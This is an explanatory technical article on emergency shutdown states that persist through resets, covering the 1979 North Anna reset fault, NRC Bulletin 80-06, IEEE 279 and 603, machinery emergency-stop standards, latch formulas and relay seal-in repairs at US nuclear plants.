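# Emergency shutdown states that persist through resets in autonomous AI controllers

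## Emergency states, resets and restarts

Many automatic control systems have an emergency state, or safe mode, that limits harm when something goes wrong. For example, a reactor closes valves and starts pumps, a machine stops moving, or an AI agent (a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out its own actions) halts. A signal puts the system into that state and is eventually cleared. Engineers have made different decisions about whether the emergency state should end when the signal clears. In the United States, the question became pressing in 1979 at a nuclear power station in Virginia.

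### North Anna, November 1979

On November 6, 1979, Virginia Electric and Power Company staff reviewed how equipment at the North Anna nuclear plant had behaved after a reactor shutdown and a safety injection, in which emergency cooling water is pumped automatically into the reactor. They found that resetting the safety injection signal returned some safety equipment to its non-safety position, as the utility later explained in correspondence with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1980). At Unit 1, pressing the reset buttons alone had moved ventilation dampers out of their emergency position.

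The utility and its architect-engineer, Stone and Webster, reviewed the drawings and found the same fault in equipment that responds to a different signal, containment depressurization actuation. Very high pressure in the containment building triggers this signal, and pumps then spray water to lower the pressure. The regulator published the list of affected equipment in March 1980 as part of Bulletin 80-06, *Engineered Safety Feature (ESF) Reset Controls*. Engineered safety features are the equipment that limits the consequences of an accident, such as emergency cooling and the valves that seal the containment.

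| Equipment | Signal reset | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recirculation spray pumps, inside and outside containment | Depressurization | Do not start if the reset comes before a timer of about three minutes runs out |
| Control room ventilation isolation dampers | Safety injection | Open |
| Safeguards area filter dampers | Depressurization | Move so that air bypasses the filters |
| Containment recirculation cooler fans | Depressurization | Restart |
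| Service water valves to containment | Depressurization | Reopen, if service water was the cooling medium before the signal |
| Service water radiation monitor sample pumps | Depressurization | Do not start if the reset comes before their timers run out |
| Condenser air ejector exhaust valves to containment | Safety injection | Reopen, after a high-radiation alarm and an injection signal had shut them |

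Most of these devices left their emergency position, but the pumps never reached theirs. The pumps start on a delay, and a reset while the timer is running cancels the order to start. For the sister Unit 2, Virginia Electric and Power Company (1979) gave delays of 195 and 210 seconds for the spray pumps and 120 seconds for the sample pumps. A reset three minutes after the signal would have been 15 seconds too early for some spray pumps and 30 seconds too early for the others.

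The utility reported a further defect at Unit 2. If operators reset the depressurization signal and the station then lost its outside power supply, three groups of spray and cooling pumps would not restart automatically when emergency power came on. A test limited to pressing the reset button and watching for movement would not have revealed this defect.

Safety injection opens a set of valves that supply steam to a turbine-driven feedwater pump, and a reset removes the command to open. The valves stayed open after a reset only by accident, because the injection signal also trips the main feedwater pumps and that trip kept them open. The utility rewired the Unit 2 circuit so that the valves would stay open whatever the main pumps were doing, and planned the same change for Unit 1.

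None of this matched North Anna's safety analysis report, which specified two separate operator actions before equipment could return to normal operation. NRC cited the utility in its *Notice of Violation* (1980) because the preoperational tests for Unit 1 had no provision for checking that feature. The inspector, whose report accompanied the citation (NRC, 1980), had reviewed every preoperational test of the equipment and its circuits and found no evidence that anyone had tested this feature.

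Surry 1 and Beaver Valley, also Stone and Webster plants, had similar designs. NRC's *Safety Function Reset Design Errors* (1979), an early notice to the commissioners, also listed Maine Yankee. According to Beaver Valley's safety analysis report, no equipment there would change position on reset. Stone and Webster and the utility began redesigning the North Anna circuits, and the bulletin required checks for the same fault at every operating power reactor in the country.

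### Signal, state, latch, release

An *actuation signal* is the order, automatic or manual, that puts equipment into its *emergency state*. A *latch* is any device or rule that keeps the emergency state in force after the signal has gone; in a reactor it is often a relay circuit. In a *reset*, the signal returns to its untripped condition, either by itself or because an operator pressed a button. *Release* is a separate, deliberate act that ends the emergency state. In a *restart*, the controller starts again from its initial state, either after a crash, power loss or update, or because it stopped responding and a timer called a watchdog restarted it.

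The designers of North Anna meant reset and release to be two acts. The wiring made them one.

Control panel labels don't always follow these definitions. *Override and Reset of Control Circuitry* (Sargent, 1982), a review of North Anna's circuits for the regulator, uses "reset" for clearing a signal that has come and gone and "override" for blocking one that is still present. By that test, the "reset" switches for containment isolation were overrides. An operator could press one while containment pressure was still high, so a cleared signal is weak evidence that the danger has passed. After such a press, the circuit blocked the automatic signal and ignored any new one until the original cause had cleared, although manual actuation still worked.

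Under the electrical standard for machinery, resetting an emergency stop may permit the machine to restart but must not itself set it moving. PLCopen, an industry association for controller programming, includes the same rule in its *Safety Software Technical Specification Part 1* (2023).

### The latch as a formula

Let time run in steps. E(t) is 1 if the system is in its emergency state at step t and 0 if it is not; trip(t) is 1 while the actuation signal is present; release(t) is 1 when somebody performs the release. Without a latch the state copies the signal:

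E(t) = trip(t)

With a latch, the next state depends on the present one as well:

E(t+1) = trip(t) OR (E(t) AND NOT release(t))

The system will be in its emergency state at the next step if the trip signal is on now, or if the system is already in that state and nobody is releasing it. Industrial controllers offer this rule as a standard component. *SR (FB)*, a reference page for the CODESYS controller programming system, gives it as one line of code: `Q1 := SET1 OR (NOT RESET AND Q1)`. Q1 is the emergency state, SET1 is the trip signal, and the input named RESET acts as the release. CODESYS calls the component set-dominant because SET1 overrides RESET when both are on, so an operator cannot release the state while the trip signal is still present.

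In the trace below, the signal comes on at step 1 and is off by step 3, and an operator performs the release at step 5. The last row repeats the latched case, but with a restart at step 4 that sets E to 0.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E without a latch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
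| E with a latch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E with a latch, restart at step 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a latch, the emergency state ends at step 3, when the signal does. The North Anna dampers behaved this way. With a latch, the state begins one step later, because the rule depends on the previous step, and continues through steps 3, 4 and 5 even though the signal has ended. It ends only with the release at step 6.

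The restart undoes this. At step 4 the controller comes back with E = 0, and at step 5 the rule gives 0 OR (0 AND 1), which is 0. The system has left its emergency state without anyone releasing it, and the operator's release at step 5 has no effect. The rule can't restore the emergency state because E was its only record of the emergency.

If the restart had come at step 2, while the signal was still on, E would have dropped to 0 for one step and returned to 1 at step 3. E stays at 0 only if the restart comes after the signal has cleared, when the latch is the only thing holding the equipment in place.

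The loss also depends on what 0 means, which in the trace is normal operation. Under PLCopen's convention, safety variables start at FALSE and FALSE must be the safe value, so a controller that follows it restarts with its outputs off. Whether the controller stays in that state depends on the conditions the designer has set for leaving it.

### Four events the state may have to outlast

The reading may return to normal. Pressure falls below its limit, or someone pulls out an emergency stop button, and the signal disappears with nobody having decided anything about the equipment. Circuits in the same plant can differ on this. Sargent found that the relays for containment isolation at North Anna stay switched until someone presses reset, while those in two of the feedwater isolation circuits generally drop back as soon as the input clears. (Most of the valves downstream had circuits of their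 own to keep them from moving.)

An operator may reset the signal, as happened at North Anna. This differs from the recovery of a reading because a person has acted, but it is less clear what that person decided. Someone who clears a signal may have no view on whether the control room dampers should open, and if the switch works as an override, the reading may still be bad.

When power fails, the equipment loses its drive and the controller may lose its memory. Either loss can end the emergency state, even if power returns. For example, the Unit 2 spray pumps could keep running through a reset if the timers had already run out, but if power was cut after the reset, the pumps could stay off when it returned.

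Controllers handle a software restart or replacement differently from a power failure. Schneider Electric documents which variables in its controllers keep their values through which events, and this depends on how the programmer declared them. The "resets" in its list are commands to the controller, so they count as restarts in the sense defined above.

| Event | Ordinary variable | "Retain" variable | "Retain persistent" variable |
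|---|---|---|---|
| Power cycle | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Warm reset | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Cold reset | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Download of a new program | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Reset to origin | Lost | Lost | Lost |

If a programmer stores the emergency state E in an ordinary variable, E survives only the end of the reading that triggered it and the operator's reset. Declaring the variable as "retain" also preserves E through a power cut, but loading a new program erases it. The most durable declaration preserves E when a program is downloaded through the company's own programming tool, but a download from an SD card still reinitializes the variable.

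Safety controllers for machinery have separate reset settings for disengaging the emergency stop button and for starting the controller. In ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual*, both settings require a manual reset by default, and the second covers both warm and cold starts. ABB allows automatic reset for either event only where the designer has made sure that the machine cannot start unexpectedly as a result.

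The two settings can differ. PLCnext's *Additional signal sequence diagrams*, from the documentation of another industrial control platform, includes a case that requires a manual reset after an emergency stop but not after start-up. The output that permits operation comes on as soon as the controller starts and goes off when an operator presses the emergency stop. After the operator disengages the button, the latch keeps the output off until someone presses reset. But if the controller restarts after the button is disengaged and before anyone presses reset, the output would come on, because the stop input reads normal and the start-up setting requires no confirmation. This is the same result as in the last row of the trace, but in a real product and caused by a configuration choice.

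### Three views

Engineers and researchers disagree about how many of these events an emergency state should outlast.

One view is that the emergency state should hold until a person ends it. Equipment should not start moving just because a reading has returned to normal or the signal has been reset. Moving it should require a separate, deliberate release.

Another view is that the requirement also covers power loss and restart. A controller that was in its emergency state when it went down should restart in that state and stay there until it receives the same release.

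The third view is that the system should recover automatically once it can do so safely, and that a restart can be part of the recovery. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) works out the conditions under which a simple base controller can keep a physical system inside a safe region while the whole computer restarts, provided that no new system-level fault occurs within a set time afterwards.

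## The case for holding the emergency state until a person ends it

Nuclear regulators and the bodies that write machinery standards mostly hold that an emergency state should last until a person ends it. The argument for this doesn't depend on operators being infallible or on the emergency state having no drawbacks.

### Why a cleared signal is poor evidence

A reading often returns to normal because the emergency equipment is working. Suppose steam from a broken pipe raises the pressure in a containment building, spray pumps start, and the spray brings the pressure down. If the pumps run only while the reading is high, they stop once it falls, even though the pipe is still leaking. The pressure then climbs until the pumps start again, and each cycle depends on another successful start. A latch keeps the pumps running until somebody has found the source of the steam.

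Readings can also return to normal for reasons unrelated to the danger. A sensor may fail, or it may be measuring one place while the trouble is in another. An operator may have blocked the signal, as the overrides Sargent found at North Anna allowed. A controller that ends the emergency whenever the signal stops can't distinguish these cases from a real recovery. A person may also fail to tell the difference, but can compare other instruments or send someone to look.

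Clearing a signal and moving equipment are also separate decisions. An operator may have a good reason to press reset, such as regaining manual control of one valve, but whether a cooling pump can safely stop depends on the temperature of what it cools.

Ending an emergency state too early also tends to do more harm than ending it too late. Opening a vent an hour too soon can release radioactive material, while keeping it shut for an extra hour is usually an inconvenience. This argument is the weakest part of the case, because some emergency states do more harm the longer they last.

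### Salem and Millstone, 1978

The regulator had a warning a year before North Anna. On September 8, 1978, it learned that operators at Salem Unit 1, a reactor in New Jersey, had routinely been venting the containment building to reduce its pressure, sometimes while a radiation monitor was signaling the vent valves to close. The operators overrode this signal by pressing two reset buttons, one for each redundant set of safety circuits. This let them open six valves while the signal was still present, according to NRC's *Containment Purging During Normal Plant Operation* (1978), a letter to the owner of another plant.

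The Salem operators' judgment about the particle alarm was reasonable, since they had first checked that the level of radioactive particles was acceptable for venting, and the releases stayed within regulatory limits. But the company investigated further and found that the same buttons also bypassed the containment isolation signal to the purge valves. If an accident had set off safety injection during the venting, those valves would not have closed automatically.

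Millstone 2 in Connecticut had a similar fault. In July 1978, its staff discovered that since May 1 they had intermittently been purging the containment (changing its air) through 48-inch valves with the isolation signals overridden. An operator could override the signals to a valve by turning its control switch to closed and then to open, which energized a relay that blocked them. The plant's architect-engineer had designed the circuit so that operators could reopen valves after an accident. The operators wanted to bypass the high-radiation signal, but the circuit also blocked every other isolation signal to those valves.

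Open purge valves give radioactive material a path to the outside. The NRC was also concerned that if the reactor lost coolant during a purge, containment pressure might be too low for emergency cooling to work properly.

The NRC attributed both events to poor management control, inadequate procedures and possibly the design. No alarm showed that a bypass was in force. The agency asked for a review of every safety circuit with a manual override. It said that overriding one signal must not bypass any other, that the controls should have physical features that help the plant restrict their use, and that each override should raise an alarm for every system it affects. These criteria for overrides did not cover what equipment should do after an ordinary reset, which was the problem at North Anna.

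### From IEEE 279 to IEEE 603

The written rule predates all of these events. Section 4.16 of IEEE 279-1971, a standard for reactor protection systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, requires that a protective action, once initiated, go to completion. Returning to operation then takes a later, deliberate act by the operator. Guidance from the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before NRC, was that a protective action an operator starts manually for a whole system should also go to completion (AEC, 1973).

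One possible reason plants were built with dampers that reopened on reset is the scope of IEEE 279. The standard defines the protection system as the devices and circuits from the sensors to the input terminals of the actuation devices, according to NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025). Dampers, pumps and valves lie beyond those terminals, so a designer could provide a signal that stayed on until an operator reset it, and count the reset as the deliberate act that section 4.16 required.

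IEEE 603, the successor standard, leaves less room for that reading. It separates the "sense and command features", which detect trouble and issue the order, from the "execute features", which carry it out. Clause 5.2 applies the completion rule to the safety system as a whole. Clause 7.3 applies it to the execute features and requires reset and release to be separate: after the sense and command features reset, the equipment must not return to normal until an operator takes a separate, deliberate action. Both clauses still allow operators to intervene deliberately. They also allow devices that protect the equipment itself, such as an overload trip on a motor, if the design basis identifies them.

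NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007), part of the plan that staff use to review license applications, directs them to check the drawings for "seal-in" features that carry protective actions to completion. A seal-in is a latch in which one of a relay's own contacts keeps the relay in its new position. A draft revision of the companion document for older plants, NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std 279* (2015), contains the same instruction for section 4.16 of that standard.

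Both documents allow the seal-in to include a time delay appropriate for the safety function. They also allow it to wait until the system has confirmed a valid protective command, provided that the system still responds fast enough.

Waiting for confirmation keeps a flicker of electrical noise from locking a plant into its emergency state. Suppose a command counts as valid once the signal has been on for two steps in a row. The rule for the latch becomes:

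E(t+1) = (trip(t) AND trip(t−1)) OR (E(t) AND NOT release(t))

A signal that lasts one step now has no effect. A signal at steps 1 and 2 puts the system in its emergency state at step 3, one step later than under the simpler rule. The response-time condition limits how much of this delay a designer can accept.

If the latch takes effect only after the permitted time delay, a reset during the delay can cancel the action, as happened with the pumps at North Anna. A sound design would have to hold the start command while the timer runs.

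Section 4.16 and its successors don't mention loss of power. Reviewers consider power loss under a different section of IEEE 279, where the NRC expects reactor trip functions to fail in the tripped state and engineered safety features to fail to a predefined safe state. For many of these safety features, the predefined state is the component's current position.

Which standard binds a plant depends on its age:

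| Plant | Standard that applies |
|---|---|
| Construction permit before January 1, 1971 | The plant's own licensing basis, or IEEE 603-1991 |
| Construction permit after that date but before May 13, 1999 | IEEE 279 or IEEE 603-1991 |
| Application filed on or after May 13, 1999 | IEEE 603-1991 |

In December 2025, the NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603. The NRC's explanation mostly concerns a new clause on common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several redundant parts. The final rule was planned for October 30, 2026, according to a rulemaking timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

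### What Bulletin 80-06 required

By 1980 it was clear that having the rule in a standard did not guarantee equipment that followed it. NRC had already written to plant owners several times about resets. It did so in the letters on purging, and again after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, when a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted. Each of these communications had addressed only a limited area of the engineered safety features, as NRC acknowledged in Bulletin 80-06. The bulletin covered all of them and required four actions from every holder of an operating license:

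1. Review the drawings of all systems serving safety functions, at the schematic level, to determine whether the equipment stays in its emergency mode after a reset of the actuation signal.
2. Test the installed equipment to demonstrate that it stays there when the signal goes away or an operator resets it, and provide a schedule for the tests.
3. Describe the planned modification or other correction for any equipment that does not stay in its emergency mode.
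4. Report the results in writing within 90 days, under oath or affirmation, with a list of the devices at fault and a schedule for correcting them.

Some of the NRC's earlier reviews had covered only logic diagrams and procedures, and the agency had found that logic diagrams may not match what is in the plant. A schematic shows the individual relays and contacts, and the test shows whether the installed wiring matches the schematic.

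NRC staff judged plant owners' replies to I&E Bulletin 80-06 by the criterion that all safety-related equipment must remain in its emergency mode after a reset. "Multiple reset sequencing" must not take it out of that mode either, and the owner should justify any exceptions. In *Technical Evaluation of the Licensee's Response to I&E Bulletin 80-06*, Kountanis (1981) applied this criterion to the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin.

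The provision on multiple resets matters where more than one signal holds a device in place. A valve might stay put when an operator resets one signal and move when the operator resets the next. A test with a single reset would have missed the weakness in North Anna's steam valve circuit. The provision on exceptions allows a movement only if the owner explains why it is safe.

The NRC included a similar rule in the requirements it drew from Three Mile Island. *Task II.E.4* lists "isolation dependability" among the items for which the agency issued requirements through NUREG-0737. Under that item, resetting the isolation signal must not automatically reopen the containment isolation valves; reopening them takes deliberate operator action. The NRC's clarification also requires operators to reopen the valves individually or line by line, rather than as a group.

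This last provision is stricter than requiring a separate release. A plant could meet that requirement with a single release button for all its equipment, but one press could then have effects that the operators had not considered, as happened at Salem.

### Emergency stops on machines

Machinery standards require a person to reset an emergency stop and then give a start command, so that the machine doesn't move as soon as the button comes out. If someone pressed the stop because a colleague's sleeve had caught in the rollers, an immediate restart could injure whoever was freeing the sleeve. Mark Eitzman, a safety and product manager at Integrated Mills Systems in Ohio, describes the start command in Control Design's *What is an emergency stop?* (2023) as "a separate, intentional, manual command".

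ISO 13850 is the international standard for the emergency stop function. Its second edition, *Safety of machinery* (2006), prohibits any start command, intended or not, from taking effect on the stopped operations until someone manually resets the stop. IEC 60204-1, the electrical standard for machinery, requires the person to reset the stop where it was triggered, and bars a restart until every active emergency stop has been reset. If two workers have pressed different buttons, both buttons must be reset before the machinery can restart.

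The sequence can be added to the latch formula. Let run(t) be 1 while the machine is moving and start(t) be 1 when somebody presses start:

run(t+1) = NOT E(t) AND (run(t) OR start(t))

In this trace the emergency stop signal comes on at step 1, an operator performs the release at step 5, and somebody presses start at steps 4 and 7.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
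| trip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Pressing start at step 4 has no effect, because the machine is still in its emergency state. The rule doesn't store the press either, so the machine stays still after the release. It moves only at step 8, after somebody presses start again.

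ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related parts of control systems, including guards and other safeguards that stop a machine without anyone pressing a button. *Manual reset function*, a post on a forum for controller programmers, quotes the relevant clause, which requires the stop to last until conditions are safe for restarting. If the risk assessment indicates it, a person must then confirm the end of the stop by a manual, separate and deliberate action. This reset works only if all the safety functions and safeguards are working, and it must not itself start any motion. The reset control must also be outside the danger zone, where the person using it can see whether anyone is inside.

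The phrase about the risk assessment is a concession to automatic recovery, since it means closing a guard can sometimes end the stop without a separate reset. This seems reasonable for a small hatch that nobody can climb through, because a closed hatch is good evidence that everyone is outside. A closed gate to a room-sized robot cell is much weaker evidence, since somebody may be standing behind it, so the case for requiring a human release is stronger there.

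The requirements for manual reset and mechanical latching are newer than the emergency stop itself. ISO lists both as significant changes from the 1996 edition of ISO 13850. A mechanically latched button stays in after the person lets go, so its physical position records the stop, and a software fault can't change that position. The current product standard, IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), defines latching as keeping the device in its actuated position until a separate manual action resets it, such as turning a key or pulling the button out. It also describes a trigger mechanism that makes the button latch at the point where it generates the stop signal. Without one, a half-pressed button might stop the machine and then spring back.

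ISO 13850 treats pressing an emergency stop button very differently from releasing it. Designers must ensure that people can decide whether to press the button without having to consider the effects. People should consider those effects at the reset, when nobody is in a hurry.

European Union law also requires the two-step sequence. Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery, which applies from January 20, 2027, requires an emergency stop device to sustain the stop command after the person lets go, until somebody specifically overrides it. Disengaging the device may only permit a restart, not cause one. The directive it replaces has the same rule in nearly the same words.

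The regulation adds new provisions on self-evolving control systems, meaning controllers whose behavior or logic can change by itself. Such a controller must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe. Manufacturers must set the limits of the safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change the settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. The regulation doesn't discuss a controller that learns to clear its own emergency stop, but the ban on such changes would appear to forbid it.

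### Equipment that has to stop and start

Engineers voting on the 1980 edition of IEEE 603 asked whether a safety system could ever stop its own equipment if only a deliberate operator action could return the system to normal. Taken literally, the rule might prevent a pump from switching off when the tank it was filling was full.

Heil (1986), in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action*, reports that the subcommittee responsible for the standard responded by changing the text to distinguish controlling a protective action, which includes terminating it, from returning to normal. The subcommittee also added that automatic control may be required, and noted in the foreword that it would examine whether the standard needed further changes. Heil, an engineer at Southern California Edison, reported on that examination. Under clause 7.3 of the 1991 edition, specific equipment may need manual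 or automatic control, including cycling, to maintain the safety function once the initial protective action is complete.

For example, take an emergency pump that keeps a steam generator supplied with water, and let low(t) be 1 when the water level is low:

pump(t) = E(t) AND low(t)

While E is 1, the pump starts when the water level is low and stops when there is enough water, without anyone having to approve each change. The system is still in its emergency state when the pump is off, because the next low reading will start the pump again. The latch holds E, which determines how the equipment responds to the water level.

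Like the spray pumps at the start of the section, the feedwater pump stops when a reading recovers. But if an operator resets the actuation signal, spray pumps without a latch no longer have a command to run, while the feedwater pump still responds to a low level because E remains 1 until somebody performs the release.

Heil's distinction makes testing harder. An inspector who sees a pump stop after a reset has to find out whether the reset or the water level stopped it. A designer might also be tempted to describe a return to normal as automatic control. Clause 7.3 limits this by allowing cycling only to maintain the safety function. The control room dampers at North Anna would not have met that condition, because opening them on reset did nothing to keep contaminated air out.

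## How reactor safety equipment is wired to hold its position after a reset

Plants that found faults under Bulletin 80-06 could often fix them by adding one relay per device or using spare contacts on an existing relay. The utilities described these repairs circuit by circuit in their replies. They also listed a good deal of equipment they wanted to leave unchanged, and the regulator often agreed.

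### Coils, contacts and switches

A relay is a switch operated by an electromagnet. When current energizes the relay's coil, the coil pulls a set of metal contacts into a new position. When the current stops, a spring moves them back. A normally open contact closes when the coil is energized, and a normally closed contact opens. The contacts can belong to separate circuits, so one relay can start a pump, shut a valve and light a lamp at the same time.

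Two contacts in series are on the same wire, one after the other, so current passes only if both are closed. This is the AND in the latch formula. The OR is two contacts in parallel, on separate branches that rejoin, where current passes if either is closed.

To build a seal-in, an engineer connects one of the relay's own normally open contacts in parallel with K, the contact that first energizes the coil. When the actuation signal closes K, current flows through it to the coil, and the relay's own contact closes. When the signal resets, K opens, but current still reaches the coil through the relay's own contact. The engineer puts a normally closed release contact in this second path, in series with the relay's own contact, so that an operator can open it after the reset to de-energize the coil.

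The type of hand switch matters too. A maintained switch stays where the operator leaves it, like a household light switch, while a spring-return switch goes back to its resting position when released, like a doorbell button. A maintained switch therefore preserves the operator's last request, which may be months old. In several of the faulty circuits, that old request took effect again as soon as the safety signal cleared.

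The devices at the end of these circuits are mostly solenoid valves and motors. A solenoid valve is a small valve moved by a coil, and it often controls the air supply to a larger valve. A motor starter is a heavy relay whose contacts connect a motor to its power supply.

### Faulty circuits at Duane Arnold

In Iowa Electric Light and Power's reply to the bulletin, Root (1980) sorted the devices that moved on reset at the Duane Arnold plant into five circuit types and marked at least 21 devices for repair.

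Eight solenoid valves on the drain and condensate lines of two turbine-driven cooling pumps do not hold their emergency position after a reset. In each circuit, the signal contact and a contact on a maintained hand switch are in series with the solenoid coil. The signal opens its contact, the coil loses current and the valve goes to its emergency position. The hand switch contact stays closed because nobody has moved the switch, so the valve moves back when a reset recloses the signal contact.

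The repair adds a contact from a new relay to the same wire. The relay is energized in normal operation, loses power when the signal arrives and stays off after the reset, which leaves a gap in the wire to the solenoid. An operator closes the gap by turning the existing hand switch to "close/reset", which energizes the relay again. The valve doesn't move until the operator makes a second turn, back to "open".

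Six more solenoid valves control air to other valves in the system that removes heat from the reactor. Their circuits had no hand switch, so the signal contact alone fed the coil and a reset restored the current. The repair adds the same kind of relay and a new spring-return switch with positions for "normal" and "reset". Since nothing else controls these solenoids, turning the switch to "reset" both releases the valve and moves it.

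In all 14 of these circuits the relay has current when everything is normal. Let K(t) be 1 while the signal contact is closed, and R(t) be 1 while the relay has current:

R(t+1) = K(t) AND (R(t) OR release(t))

The signal opens the contact, so trip is the same as NOT K, and the system is in its emergency state when the relay is out, so E is the same as NOT R. Negating both sides gives:

E(t+1) = trip(t) OR (E(t) AND NOT release(t))

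This is the latch formula again, with the emergency state stored as an absence of current. A power failure therefore also drops the relay, and the valve stays in its emergency position when power returns.

The four automatic depressurization valves work the other way around. They let steam out of the reactor to lower its pressure so that low-pressure pumps can inject water. The signal closes a contact, which energizes the solenoid. A hand switch contact in parallel could also energize the solenoid but is normally open, so a reset cuts off the solenoid's only current. The repair adds a relay that seals in when the signal contact closes and keeps the solenoid energized after a reset. An operator releases the relay by turning the hand switch to "close/reset".

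The utility also planned to replace the maintained switches on these four valves with switches that spring back to "auto". A maintained switch left at "close/reset" would keep the relay's holding path broken, so the relay would not latch in the next emergency.

One motor had a similar fault. The signal contact fed its starter coil through a hand switch contact that is closed in the "auto" position, so the motor stopped when a reset opened the signal contact. This repair needed no new relay because an existing auxiliary relay and the hand switch had spare contacts for the seal-in. Turning the switch briefly to "stop" releases the seal-in. Current holds the emergency state in both this circuit and the depressurization valves, so a power failure can end that state.

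### A valve with a motor

The remaining two devices are motor-operated bypass valves on the discharge side of the pumps that recirculate water through the reactor. Each valve has no return spring, so it stays where the motor leaves it. The motor's starter has two coils, one to open the valve and one to close it.

The original circuit followed these rules:

opening coil = (switch at "open") AND NOT trip AND NOT (valve fully open)

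closing coil = ((switch at "close") OR trip) AND NOT (valve fully closed)

The last condition in each rule comes from a limit switch, a contact that opens when the valve reaches the end of its travel. The safety signal works through two contacts: a normally closed one in series with the opening coil, which blocks any command to open the valve, and a normally open one in parallel with the hand switch, which sends the command to close it.

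This circuit works correctly while the signal is present, but the hand switch causes a problem when the signal resets. It is a maintained switch, so it is still at "open" from the last time an operator used it. There is also no trip and the valve isn't fully open, so every condition for the opening coil is met.

The repair replaces the hand switch with one that springs back to "normal". With that switch alone, an operator would have to hold it for as long as the valve was moving, so the repair also adds a seal-in from auxiliary contacts on the two coils. A brief turn of the switch, or the safety signal, starts the motor, and the seal-in keeps it running until the limit switch opens.

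| Event | Original circuit | Repaired circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | Valve open, switch left at "open" | Valve open, switch at "normal" |
| Signal arrives | Closing coil runs the motor | Closing coil runs the motor and seals in |
| Valve fully closed | Limit switch stops the motor | Limit switch stops the motor and ends the seal-in |
| Signal resets | Opening coil gets current and the valve reopens | Neither coil gets current and the valve stays shut |
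| Operator turns switch to "open" | Switch is already there | Opening coil runs the motor and the valve opens |

The repair also lets the valve finish closing if the reset comes while it is still moving. In the original circuit, the closing coil would lose its current and the opening coil would gain it, so the valve would reverse. The seal-in now keeps the valve moving until it is closed. The North Anna spray pumps lacked this protection when a reset came before their timers had run out.

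After the repaired valve closes, it stays shut because its motor receives no command to run, so no relay is needed to hold it there. The switch springs back when released, so it can't leave an old command active.

In March 1982, the Tennessee Valley Authority told NRC that it would make valve position part of the latch at its Watts Bar plant. It would put a limit switch in the solenoid circuit of eight valves on the steam generators' blowdown lines, which carry away impurities. Once the signal had shut one of these valves, the valve would stay shut until an operator turned its hand switch to "open". For twelve feedwater valves, the utility chose a new relay and switch instead. Operators would reset these separately for each steam generator and each redundant set of circuits, so that no single action could release them all.

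### What Duane Arnold counted as a reset

Root defined "reset" narrowly, as either a reading returning to the safe side of its trip point or an operator clearing the trip logic after the reading has returned. The definition excluded any later reset, such as that of a lockout relay. The review also did not cover whether a later reset might cause several devices to move together.

A lockout relay stays tripped after its input clears until somebody resets it, and one relay can pass a single signal to many devices. Under Root's definition, a valve held shut only by a lockout relay would pass the review, because it stays shut when the actuation signal resets. But it might open, along with several others, when an operator reset the lockout relay. The regulator's staff intended their criterion on multiple resets to catch this problem.

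The definition also excluded overrides, since it assumed that the reading had already recovered. Root covered overrides in a separate attachment answering an earlier NRC letter. Key-operated switches could override all the signals to certain valves on the reactor water sampling, nitrogen supply and containment air monitoring lines. If an accident signal had shut one of these valves, turning the key would reopen it. Root acknowledged that this did not meet the NRC's criterion that neither an override nor a reset should move a valve.

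An ordinary reset would not reopen them, because each had either a lockout relay or a spring-return switch. The plant relied on key control to prevent misuse of the override. The shift supervising engineer kept the keys, and an operator could not remove a key while the switch was in the override position.

### Why a drawing was not enough

A logic diagram shows the conditions under which equipment should act, but not the individual contacts and switches. A logic diagram for the Duane Arnold bypass valves could correctly show that the safety signal closes the valve and the hand switch opens it. But it might not show whether the switch stays at "open" or springs back, and the fault depended on that. The NRC had objected that logic diagrams may not match the plant.

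The best evidence that plants needed to run a test as well as review their schematics comes from San Onofre 1 in California. The plant had already reviewed its drawings when it ran the reset test on May 9, 1981. According to Haynes (1981), in *IE Bulletin 80-06 Engineered Safety Feature (ESF) Reset Controls*, three valves moved back to their normal positions, which the review had not predicted. Engineers then rechecked the circuits and found that they should have expected this. The test had revealed a mistake in reading the drawings, whereas the bulletin mainly addressed mistakes in the drawings themselves.

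During safety injection, the three valves switch the charging pumps, which add water to the reactor coolant, from their usual tank to a larger tank of borated water. Boron absorbs neutrons and helps keep the reactor shut down. Because of the mistake, a reset during an accident would have switched the pumps back to water that might contain no boron. The utility planned to install a seal-in at the next refueling outage. Until then, it changed its emergency instructions so that operators would set the valves' controls to the emergency position before pressing reset.

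Reviewers could also wrongly flag equipment that holds its position after a reset. The Tennessee Valley Authority first listed five valves at Watts Bar as moving on reset, then removed them from the list after determining that they didn't.

After a reset test at Kewaunee, the utility reported no faults, and the control room indicators had shown all the equipment staying in its emergency position. But Kountanis reports that an NRC inspector found someone had switched off the high-pressure injection pumps before the reset, so the test couldn't show whether a reset would stop them. The inspector's report called for a change to the procedure before the next shutdown, and Kountanis accepted the plant's reply on that basis.

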